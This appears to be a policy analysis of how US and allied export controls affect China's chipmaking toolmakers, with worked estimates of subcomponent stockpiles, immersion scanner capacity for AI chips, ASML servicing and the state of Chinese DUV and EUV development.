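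Demand did shift in this way. The finance chief of Applied Materials told analysts that American restrictions had closed off about 10% of the Chinese market in the company's 2024 financial year and more than twice that share in 2025. Chinese toolmakers could compete for much of that business. But the company in the example has more orders than it can fill and could raise its prices, whereas real Chinese toolmakers were cutting theirs. Most of them probably had spare capacity, at least for the kinds of tool they compete with one another to sell.

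The alternative explanation is that Chinese toolmakers lost only American parts, so how they would manage without any foreign parts remains untested. McGuire cites a congressional investigation as evidence that allied companies can quickly replace American suppliers of whole tools. It found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not supply more than tripled, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, a blog post based on a European Commission study, likewise argues that suppliers in other countries took over the business that American companies lost. McGuire says this also happened with subcomponents but gives no figures for them. He is probably right about standard parts, since many tools can take parts from competing suppliers.

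Allied suppliers might still have held back out of caution. Rhodium Group thought some would worry that a listed toolmaker could later receive the Footnote 5 designation, which would bring their sales to it under American rules. The toolmakers' growth in 2025 suggests that such caution was not widespread, unless the toolmakers were using stockpiled parts.

Those stocks may have been large. Rhodium wrote in December 2024 that Chinese suppliers had been stockpiling components for years, and predicted that losing American sellers was unlikely to hold them back much. How long a stockpile lasts depends on how quickly the toolmaker grows and what else it can buy. Suppose a hypothetical toolmaker builds 120 etch tools a year, each with two American and two Japanese power supplies. If it loses its American supplier at the end of 2024 with 480 American units in stock, they will last two years at its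 current rate of production.

| What happens next | Units taken from stock in 2025 | Stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays the same | 240 | End of 2026 |
| Output grows 35% a year | 324 | May 2026 |
| Output grows 35% a year, and Japanese units fill half the gap | 162 | May 2027 |

In all three cases the company builds every tool it planned in 2025, so its sales for that year don't show how long it can continue. A company whose sales rise by a third each year looks healthy, but it uses up its stock of subcomponents faster than one with flat sales and so runs short sooner.

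Sales figures also don't show whether toolmakers can get subcomponents good enough for advanced chips, a weakness that matters more for AI chips. A toolmaker could double its sales of 28 nm tools without obtaining a power supply good enough for 5 nm. Most Chinese tools go into lines that make older chips, and Rhodium Group judged that even Naura's and AMEC's best products were well behind the leading edge. CSIS's 2026 article *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* suggests that the two companies' recent gains came mainly from these older lines, and cites a report that Naura supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production.

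The results for 2025 are therefore good evidence that Chinese toolmakers could keep growing without fresh supplies of American parts. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if Japanese and European suppliers stopped selling too, or about parts for the most advanced tools. McGuire's case for tighter controls is about that wider cut-off, so the toolmakers' growth does not refute it.

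### What would tell the two explanations apart

The toolmakers' stocks of parts would be better evidence than their sales. Annual reports usually list raw materials, which include purchased parts, separately from finished goods. Dividing the value of those materials by the value used each month gives the number of months the company could keep going without deliveries. If that number falls steadily after December 2024 while sales rise, the company is using up its stockpile, but if it holds steady, the company has found other suppliers. Total inventory is a worse measure because it includes finished tools awaiting final approval in customers' fabs, so it may rise only because approval is slow.

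Delivery times would also help reveal a shortage, because customers wait longer and their unfilled orders and deposits grow faster than the toolmaker's shipments. Trade statistics could show only roughly whether Japanese parts replaced American ones, because customs codes group many valves, pumps and power supplies for chip tools with those for other industries.

For advanced chips, qualification tests would provide the most useful evidence. If an etch tool passes at 7 nm with its American power supply and fails when only that part is replaced, the replacement is the obstacle. One such failure would be better evidence about advanced production than another year of record sales. But toolmakers and fabs have commercial reasons not to publish these results, and a failed tool may contain several new parts, making it hard to tell which one caused the failure.

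A matching cut-off by Japan and Europe would test the thesis most directly, if it outlasted the stockpiles. Toolmakers with two years of parts in stock might look unharmed until the parts ran out, then stop shipping within months.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Some critics argue that the controls hurt the United States by pushing Chinese companies to replace American suppliers sooner than they otherwise would have. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, part of a 2024 CSIS series, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich say that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to design American tools out of their production lines. American firms lost business to Chinese toolmakers and to companies in third countries, and with it money they would have spent on research. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with Chinese sales to lose,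 paid for the study.

A 2026 CSIS article by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell explains why export controls might succeed where subsidies had not. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy domestic chips and tools, but they resisted because foreign products were usually better. The controls gave them their own reason to switch. Hale relayed a similar conclusion in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, published on the technology news site TechRadar in September 2026.

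The mechanism is plausible for subcomponents, where a fab normally gains little from testing a new supplier. Suppose that it costs a fab $2 million in engineers' time and lost wafers to qualify a second source for a part, and that a sudden cut-off without one would cost $50 million. If p is the chance of a cut-off, the test is worth paying for when

p × $50 million > $2 million,

that is, when p is above 4%. A fab that puts the risk at 1% will leave the Chinese supplier's sample on the shelf. If an export ban on a neighbouring company raises its estimate to 20%, it will test the sample, and the supplier gets the production experience that no subsidy could buy.

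Allen replies that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for it, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking tools, including a 30% Chinese share of 14–20 nm equipment and a domestic immersion scanner, both by 2025. AMEC received an investment from the state's chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the first broad controls. He also points to solar cells and electric cars, where China built strong domestic supply chains without American export controls. By late 2024, Tesla's Shanghai factory was getting over 95% of its parts locally.

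These examples show that China did not need export controls to start replacing foreign suppliers, but the controls may still have affected the pace. Allen accepts that they made both the government and Chinese companies keener on local tools. He argues that this is not enough, because toolmakers also need parts and expert help, and the later controls made both harder to get. He found that research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before the controls and kept growing afterwards, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. That fits his view that the controls held the companies back, although he notes that the figures can't prove it. Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign tools in those years, which may have left them with less money for domestic ones.

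The case that the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers rests mainly on market share. CSIS's 2026 article compares their 10–15% share of the domestic tool market before the controls with the industry association's figure of 35% for 2025. The association's way of counting probably accounts for part of the jump, though Yole Group's lower estimates also nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025. But subsidies, a boom in fab building and pressure from Beijing to buy local equipment also raised the share, and market share alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

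The timing is better evidence. The threat of controls probably did speed up substitution, but mostly before Washington restricted subcomponents in 2022. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, which Allen says shook both the Chinese government and business leaders. The following year the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain, though no significant American controls applied to it. In terms of the sum above, YMTC's estimate of p was already well past the point where finding new suppliers was worth the money. When a company already expects a ban on parts, imposing one can't add much to its fear, and relaxing the ban would not persuade it that American supply was safe again.

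Replacing American subcomponents brings China closer to full independence only if the replacements are Chinese. When Naura swaps an American power supply for a Japanese one, the American company loses a sale, but China still depends on a foreign supplier. Hengyunchang's flat sales in 2025 suggest that the December 2024 listings did not set off a rush to Chinese power supplies.

The two sides agree more about American-only controls than their conclusions suggest. Reinsch and colleagues want Washington to limit further unilateral restrictions and offer allies incentives to adopt shared ones. Allen, who supports strong controls, thinks half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and few of its benefits. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead,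 and wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with more investment at home. The ban on American subcomponents fits Allen's description of a half measure, because it gave Chinese toolmakers a strong reason to find other suppliers and left Japanese and European companies free to supply them.

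## Does immersion lithography limit China more than subcomponents do?

When Washington cut off American subcomponents, Chinese toolmakers could turn to Japanese and European suppliers, but Chinese fabs have almost no alternative to ASML for immersion scanners. ASML sells 90% of these machines by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate, and nearly 99% by another estimate that Tom's Hardware reports. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), an American think tank, told Congress that China depends on them for all its advanced AI chips and for the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips. But China already owns several hundred immersion scanners, and its current AI chip production probably needs only a small fraction of them.

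### Printing lines finer than the light allows

An immersion scanner projects a quarter-size image of the photomask's pattern onto the wafer. A laser fires thousands of pulses of 193 nm light a second through the mask, and a projection lens just above the wafer focuses the light through a film of water. The wafer lies on a stage that moves in step with the mask, so that a narrow band of light sweeps across one small rectangle at a time. About a hundred rectangles cover the wafer, and a fast machine exposes them all in 11 to 13 seconds. DUV scanners use transparent lenses in ordinary air, whereas EUV scanners need mirrors in a vacuum (TrendForce, 2025).

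The finest pattern that one exposure can print depends on the wavelength, λ, and on the numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. NA stays below 1 in air, but water immersion raises it to as much as 1.35. The smallest half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35, or about 36 nm, and lines must be at least 72 nm apart. At the 7 nm node, whose name no longer describes any real dimension, the closest wires are roughly 40 nm apart.

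Multipatterning lets a fab make wires closer together than its scanner can print in one exposure. The fab can print every second wire, etch the pattern, then print the wires in between. Or it can print lines 80 nm apart, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for each line, and the fab uses the walls, which are 40 nm apart, as the pattern for etching. Forming the walls takes only one exposure, but cutting them into separate wires takes more.

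When a fab splits a layer between exposures, the result depends heavily on overlay, how closely one printed pattern lines up with another. Suppose wires and gaps are both 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 2.5 nm off target, the overlay figure Tom's Hardware gives for ASML's current immersion scanners. Each wire then has a gap of 17.5 nm on one side and 22.5 nm on the other. With an error of 5 nm, the gaps are 15 and 25 nm, and a much larger error would join neighbouring wires. American export rules use overlay to determine which scanners are too advanced to sell, according to *Lithography*, a 2024 article by Lithos Graphien, an anonymous lithography engineer.

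Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison of 7 nm processes in which the process without EUV uses about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second layer of wiring, and the process with EUV uses about 10. If each additional mask spoiled 1% of the chips, nine more would spoil almost 9%.

### ASML's machines in China

China has about 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026). Its writer, an anonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, is probably the same person as Lithos Graphien (2024). Some much larger totals include other machines. For example, an ASML executive's figure of about 1,400, reported by TechPowerUp, covers all types of DUV scanners as well as measuring tools.

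Chinese fabs bought many of their immersion scanners while governments were tightening export rules. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese buyers bought 26% of ASML's immersion scanners in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. The about 90 scanners bought in 2024 make up roughly a quarter of China's current fleet.

The Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced immersion models in late 2023. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The NXT:1980i can also print 7 nm chips, but the rules blocked its sale only to certain advanced Chinese fabs. The Foundation for American Innovation told Congress that Chinese companies stockpile these machines or move them to advanced lines after importing them. When news of a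 Chinese EUV prototype broke in December 2025, CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argued that the older machines were the real threat.

ASML may be about to add another model, the NXT:1965i. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar urges US engagement with the Netherlands to close export control loopholes*, chairman John Moolenaar complained that ASML was exploiting a loophole with this model, and he wanted the Dutch government to treat it at least as strictly as the NXT:1980i.

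### Is there enough scanner time?

The American Enterprise Institute estimated in April 2026 that the 90 or so machines from 2024 could support "several million" 7 nm wafers, assuming each machine exposes at least 275 wafers an hour. At that rate, 90 machines running every hour of the year would make 217 million exposures, or 2.4 million each.

Making a 7 nm chip takes about 80 lithography steps. If a dozen of them need two exposures each, a wafer needs 92 exposures in total, or 116 if they need four each. Dividing the 90 machines' annual exposures by these totals gives between 1.9 and 2.4 million wafers a year if the machines never stopped, so "several million" is close to the theoretical maximum.

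Scanners stop for maintenance, mask changes and test wafers, and they wait when other tools are delayed. The table is based on scanners achieving 60% of their maximum output and spending a fifth of their time on advanced processors, with the rest going to memory and older chips. It also uses a figure of 60 large AI chips per wafer. The cautious case uses a 20% yield, the low figure the institute cites for SMIC's 5 nm process, and the favourable case uses 40%.

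| | Cautious case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per wafer | 116 | 92 |
| Wafers a year, machines never stopping | 1.87 million | 2.36 million |
| At 60% of the maximum | 1.12 million | 1.41 million |
| One fifth for advanced processors | 224,000 | 283,000 |
| Working AI chips a year | 2.7 million | 6.8 million |

Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor chips, according to the institute. Even the cautious case, which uses a fifth of the scanners China bought in a single year, exceeds that. If those scanners ran at 40% of their maximum instead of 60%, they would still make about 1.8 million chips. At 60%, meeting Huawei's target would take between four and eleven scanners out of 350.

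The calculation probably overstates the scanner time needed, because it assigns every exposure to an immersion machine, whereas fabs print coarse layers on cheaper dry scanners. The count of 80 steps may also already include some of the repeated exposures. However, the finest layers need scanners with very good overlay that match one another closely, so a fab can't use just any eleven. There is no public count of such machines on SMIC's advanced lines, and Huawei's phone processors also take up time on those lines. Still, the whole fleet would run short only if these complications raised the requirement many times over.

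Memory production uses much more scanner time than AI processors do. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, will start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Assuming 20 immersion exposures per wafer, CXMT would need 84 million exposures a year, or about 58 scanners running at 60% of their maximum throughput. Tom's Hardware argues that CXMT's growth depends more on lithography than on factory space. A shortage of immersion scanners would therefore probably affect memory before AI processors, and could reduce AI chip output indirectly by limiting the supply of HBM, which is made from DRAM.

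Scanner time is unlikely to be the binding constraint on current output of AI processors, since another hundred immersion scanners would add few chips. But the quality of its scanners can still limit China even when it has more scanners than it needs, because EUV would need fewer steps and would probably raise yield. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, 2026) found that SMIC's latest DUV process works for a phone processor but expects low yields on much larger AI chips.

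China could also expand AI processor output for some time without buying more immersion scanners, by moving suitable machines from older lines. That would reduce its output of older chips, and the moved machines would still need engineers and spare parts.

### What happens if ASML stops servicing them?

Servicing and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The company has a repair centre in Beijing. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* explains that the foreign direct product rule does not explicitly cover servicing after a sale, which helped ASML keep servicing its machines in China.

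Some spare parts are already harder to get. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said the company can service most machines in China but can't use export-controlled American spares. The House committee found that ASML had applied for American licences to send items to two restricted Chinese fabs and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. The Commerce Department had approved none of the applications when the committee saw them.

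Spare parts for scanners matter most for current output. A fab with plenty of etch tools can lose one and carry on, but a scanner with a worn-out laser or a faulty sensor prints nothing, or prints too inaccurately for a 7 nm chip. Lithos Graphien, an engineer, wrote in 2024 that immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. He or she expected the restricted models to work well into 2025 even if parts stopped arriving, but said that each would eventually become an "idle boat anchor". Fudzilla, summarising a *Financial Times* report, wrote that China's newest production lines were running on the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. That is weak evidence of how long these scanners can last without support, because ASML was still allowed to provide some.

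Chinese fabs, including SMIC's, are also using grey-market parts and reverse engineering to improve the overlay, stability and speed of ASML's scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Independent engineers help fit the upgrades, which include new stages, lenses and sensors. These fabs can evidently get some foreign subcomponents despite the controls, though perhaps not enough to maintain 350 machines.

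A complete servicing ban would take effect gradually. If 15% of the remaining scanners broke down beyond local repair each year, 215 of the 350 would still work after three years, and engineers could take spares from the broken ones. If Beijing gave AI chips priority, it could easily find four to eleven scanners for them.

But a scanner can become too inaccurate for 7 nm chips long before it breaks down, and can then keep printing 28 nm chips for years. If 40 scanners are accurate enough for AI chips when servicing ends, and half of those remaining drift out of tolerance each year, only five would still be accurate enough after three years. That would meet Huawei's 2026 target in the favourable case but not in the cautious one. The rates in both examples are invented. The real ones depend on how well Chinese engineers can calibrate the machines themselves, which matters more for AI chips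 than the size of the fleet.

Congress may soon test this. By late November 2026, the Senate's defence bill included the MATCH Act's ban on sales and servicing, according to @lithos_graphein. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* reports that allies would have 150 days to align their own controls. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

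@lithos_graphein thinks ending servicing would be a serious mistake. Once ASML left, Chinese engineers could freely take the machines apart and access operating data that, by the engineer's account, even the fabs can't see today. ASML uses this data to improve its scanners, and a Chinese toolmaker could do the same.

The argument about taking machines apart is fairly weak, because scanners average about $70 million each and China could already afford to sacrifice one or two to study them. The argument about data is stronger, because a toolmaker learns how drift and wear develop from many machines in daily use and can't learn this by dismantling one. But it relies on one anonymous engineer's description of what the data contains and how well ASML protects it. Losing ASML's engineers would also almost certainly harm Chinese fabs, which weighs against the argument.

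### China's own immersion scanner

Chinese companies have been trying to replace these machines for years. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the established scanner maker, announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but according to Tom's Hardware, no fab has used it.

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022 and affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, got further. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in September 2025. The *Financial Times* compared the scanner with ASML's 2008 NXT:1950i and reported plans to bring the Chinese machine into production lines from 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*, SMIC had probably just started printing first patterns and was not yet making chips with it.

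In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The next day, Potkin (2026), for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders had set it up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital, and it had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin's single source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

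Reports differ on whether the first five machines have arrived. Potkin wrote on 28 July that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT would receive machines later in the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five and that fabs had begun testing them. In early November, CFi.CN's *Mass-Production Breakthrough for Domestic DUV Lithography Machines* (2026) still said about five deliveries were expected during 2026. The Chinese financial site may have repeated the July reports, so its article doesn't establish whether the machines had arrived. Aishengna has not published the machine's speed or overlay.

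Five machines are about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML ships in a year. Even 20 would be fewer than a quarter of what Chinese fabs bought in 2024. If China lost 15% of its ASML fleet each year after a servicing ban, it would need about 50 equally fast and accurate machines to replace the first year's losses. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that China could make immersion scanners on a commercial scale in two to five years, while the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives a date of around 2035.

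### Whose parts were late?

Reports differ on where the late parts for the new scanner came from. Tom's Hardware's survey of Chinese toolmakers says they came from Japan, but the same sentence calls the companies that delivered late "local suppliers".

Two other accounts of The Information's report are clearer. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* says that most parts are Chinese, that some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers have reduced output. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) says the same. The survey probably merged two facts, the Japanese origin of some parts and the delays at Chinese suppliers. Potkin's report for Reuters doesn't discuss the parts.

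If the late parts were Chinese, there is no longer a clear public example of a shortage of foreign parts limiting a Chinese tool. The delays would instead show how hard it is for Chinese suppliers to make scanner parts. Subcomponents would then be the binding constraint on how many scanners Aishengna can build in 2026, but not on how many AI chips China makes, because China still prints those chips with ASML's machines.

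No public source identifies the Japanese parts. Tom's Hardware considers Chinese suppliers weak in lasers and precision lenses. The table gives its figures for both, and for two other things a fab needs to use a scanner: photoresist and the machine that applies and develops it.

| Item | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm laser | Cymer, Coherent (US) and Gigaphoton (Japan), over 80% of the market together | RSLaser has a prototype for 65 nm and 90 nm-class scanners |
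| Projection lens | Zeiss (Germany), ASML's only supplier | No market share given |
| Coating and developing machine | Tokyo Electron (Japan), 89% of the world market in 2022 | Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is aiming for 14 nm |
| Immersion photoresist | Mainly four Japanese companies | Under 1% of the market |

A scanner can depend completely on one subcomponent, such as its lens. The House committee quotes ASML's 2024 annual report, in which the company warned that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a prolonged period. A Chinese toolmaker with every other part but no suitable lens would be in the same position.

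### Would free access to parts be enough?

If Aishengna could buy Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers, it could probably build better scanners. It still might not match ASML, because accuracy depends on how all the parts work together. Suppose that four independent sources each contribute 1 nm of overlay error: distortion in the lens, movement of the stage, heating of the wafer and measurement of its position. The total error is

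√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 nm.

A perfect lens would reduce the total error only to √3 nm, or about 1.7 nm. To halve the total, the toolmaker would have to halve all four errors. Engineers have to find the largest source of error, correct it and repeat, and the result depends on software as well as parts. Lithos Graphien says that many of the overlay improvements in ASML's scanners came from software, through better correction methods or additional measurements.

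Nikon has access to Japanese and Western suppliers and decades of experience, but it has struggled to sell its immersion scanners. @lithos_graphein considers them as good as ASML's but says Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs. According to Tom's Hardware, Nikon sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. Good parts, and even a good machine, have not been enough to win customers that already use ASML's equipment.

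The engineer overstates the case in concluding that continued exports of some ASML scanners would block Chinese competitors forever. Nikon's customers can choose ASML, but Chinese fabs have to prepare to lose that option, and Beijing's purchasing rule also pushes them toward Chinese tools. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner while it still runs ASML's. Nikon's experience is better evidence of how hard it is to persuade a fab to change scanners than of whether China can build one.

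TrendForce also expects the harder work to come after mass production begins, when fabs must use the new machines to make competitive chips at a reasonable cost. It notes that ASML delivered EUV prototypes to customers in 2007–2008, but TSMC did not use the technology for mass production until 2018. Aishengna could move faster because it can follow ASML's example instead of developing a new technology. But even with better parts, a fab needs many months of production to learn how a new scanner behaves.

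China therefore has to overcome problems with both parts and integration to become fully independent, which makes lithography harder than etching or deposition. Chinese companies already sell large numbers of etch tools, so suppliers can test new power supplies in machines that fabs use every day. A Chinese maker of lasers or lenses for immersion scanners has perhaps five machines in which to prove its product. Aishengna plans to deliver 20 scanners in 2027, and the outcome may show which obstacle is larger. If it falls far short of 20 while fabs are asking for more, parts are probably the main problem. If it delivers all 20 and fabs keep them on 28 nm lines while ASML's machines print the 7 nm layers, integration is more likely the main problem.

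## How far off are Chinese EUV machines, and how reliable are the lithography forecasts?

China has a prototype EUV machine that produces light, but no report up to late 2026 describes a working chip made with it. The most detailed public forecast puts large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines between 2037 and 2044, and the arrival of Chinese immersion machines good enough for 7 nm between 2032 and 2038. Both ranges are based almost entirely on the history of one company, ASML, so they could easily be off by several years in either direction.

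### What EUV would add

An EUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of an immersion scanner's. Its mirrors focus a narrower cone of light than an immersion lens does, with a numerical aperture of 0.33 in ASML's standard machines. Even so, the smallest theoretical half-pitch falls from 36 nm to about 10 nm (0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33). Fabs achieve about 13 nm in practice. The closest wires on a 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of 20 nm, so an EUV scanner can print them in a single exposure.

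EUV's advantage grows below 7 nm. For a 7 nm chip, a fab has to halve an immersion scanner's 72 nm line spacing only once. The closest wires on a 5 nm chip are about 30 nm apart, so the fab has to halve the spacing twice, and each halving adds more deposition, etching and cutting. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Chinese fabs have come close to 5 nm this way. The experts it cites think that larger chips, lower yields and longer production times will probably make further steps uneconomic.

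*EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss also doubts that low-yield multipatterning is viable in the long run. Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Beijing may also be willing to fund production at a loss that no commercial fab would accept.

### Light source, mirrors and wafer stage

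Air and glass absorb light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. The three hardest subsystems are the light source, the mirrors and the stage that carries the wafer. TrendForce estimates that the light source, optics, photomask and vacuum environment each took about ten years of research to get nearly ready for mass production.

The light source in current machines sends 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a chamber, where a laser hits each droplet twice, as heise online's *EUV Lithography* explains. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second heats it into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nm. A curved mirror called the collector gathers that light. Tin also settles on the collector and dims it, so fabs have to replace the collector regularly.

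Very few companies can make the parts of this source. *Thickness Determines Speed* (Wang, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes how ASML secured them. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, which builds the complete source. The German company Trumpf is the only supplier of the drive laser, which weighs more than 17 tonnes and has several hundred thousand parts. Zeiss supplies the collector and all the other mirrors, and ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them.

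The mirrors consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even the best reflect only about 70% of the light. If the light bounces 11 times between the source and the wafer, counting the photomask, the share that arrives is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%.

If each mirror reflected 65% instead, the share would be 0.65¹¹, or about 0.9%. A five-point shortfall in reflectivity therefore loses more than half the light, and the source would have to be more than twice as powerful to compensate. The mirrors also have to be smooth and correctly shaped to a fraction of a nanometre, or the pattern blurs.

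The stage moves the wafer through the light at high speed and has to keep it within about a nanometre of its intended path. ASML's machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. In a vacuum, the stage can't float on a cushion of air, and there is no air to cool its motors. Wang cites Chinese brokers' estimates that the optics make up 24–33% of a lithography machine's value, the light source 15–20% and the stage 12–15%.

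### A prototype with salvaged parts

The most advanced known Chinese EUV machine is in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. The team enlarged it to get more power after failing to match ASML's size. Two people with knowledge of the project said it generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Tom's Hardware still described it in August 2026 as a prototype that had not produced chips.

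The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Recruits work under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed earn bonuses. Reuters' sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans' knowledge.

Much of the hardware is foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys parts from ASML's suppliers on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the prototype operational by feeding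 the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

This is some of the best evidence that a subcomponent can limit a Chinese tool. The engineers could assemble a machine that produces light, but they lacked good mirrors. Secondhand parts can support one prototype far more easily than a production line. A company selling 20 machines a year needs 20 matching sets of mirrors, and auctions of old equipment can't provide those.

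The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Meeting either date would be impressive, but neither is for mass production. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019.

### How much is 15 watts?

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported that it had an output of more than 15 W and that Chinese companies made 90% of its components. Like ASML, Langdao fires a laser at tin. Wang thinks the prototype matters because earlier Chinese work had produced only separate parts, while Langdao got the laser, droplets, collector, vacuum system and controls to work together.

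The power of the light source determines how long each wafer must be exposed. If a wafer needs 10 seconds of exposure with a 600 W source, plus 8 seconds for loading and movement, the scanner processes 200 wafers an hour. With a 15 W source and the same mirrors, the exposure takes 400 seconds, and the scanner processes about nine wafers an hour.

| Source | EUV power | Stage reached | Wafers an hour in this example |
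|---|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | Over 15 W | Prototype | 9 |
| Japanese consortium, 2010 | 104 W | Laboratory record | 55 |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | In use | 113 |
| ASML, 2026 | 600 W | Its most powerful industrial source | 200 |
| ASML, 2026 | 1,000 W | Proof of concept | 257 |

ASML's 2018 figure comes from a Hungarian report, HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), and the two 2026 figures come from Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. ASML reached 1,000 W with stronger laser pulses, 100,000 droplets a second and better shaping of each droplet. It sees "a reasonably clear path toward 1,500 watts", according to a Reuters report that CGTN (2026) republished. A Chinese company that reached 600 W several years from now would therefore probably still be behind ASML.

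Langdao's source produces 15 W of EUV light with a 1,000 W drive laser, so it converts about 1.5% of the laser's power. ASML's drive lasers reach up to 40,000 W, according to heise online, and its 600 W of EUV light is also 1.5% of that. If the two companies measure output at the same point, Langdao's main shortfall is in the laser. But a stronger laser brings more heat and tin debris, so Langdao can't simply scale up the rest of its design. If Langdao measured its 15 W close to the plasma, before the collector lost some of the light, its gap with ASML would be wider.

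The source can also run for more than 100 hours, or about four days, but a fab needs months of steady light. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that the power and running time are the company's own specifications and may not describe the model on show. The 90% figure may not mean much either, because the remaining tenth could include the parts that are hardest to replace. Staff at the fair told the Chinese news outlet Shanghai Observer (2026) that the source was suitable for exposure tests and three to five years from mass production, which would put mass production of the source alone in 2029–2031.

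In a second Chinese effort, Zhao Yongpeng's team at the Harbin Institute of Technology makes plasma with an electrical discharge instead of relying on a laser alone. The output of about 100 W sometimes given for this source has no clear origin. techovedas' *How China’s Game-Changing EUV Breakthrough is a Challenge to ASML Dominance* reports that the project won a provincial innovation prize but gives no wattage. Discharge sources tend to overheat and corrode their electrodes. A Chinese commentary cited by TrendForce (2025) says that using a laser for some of the heating should help, but the method still struggles to match ASML's in performance and reliability.

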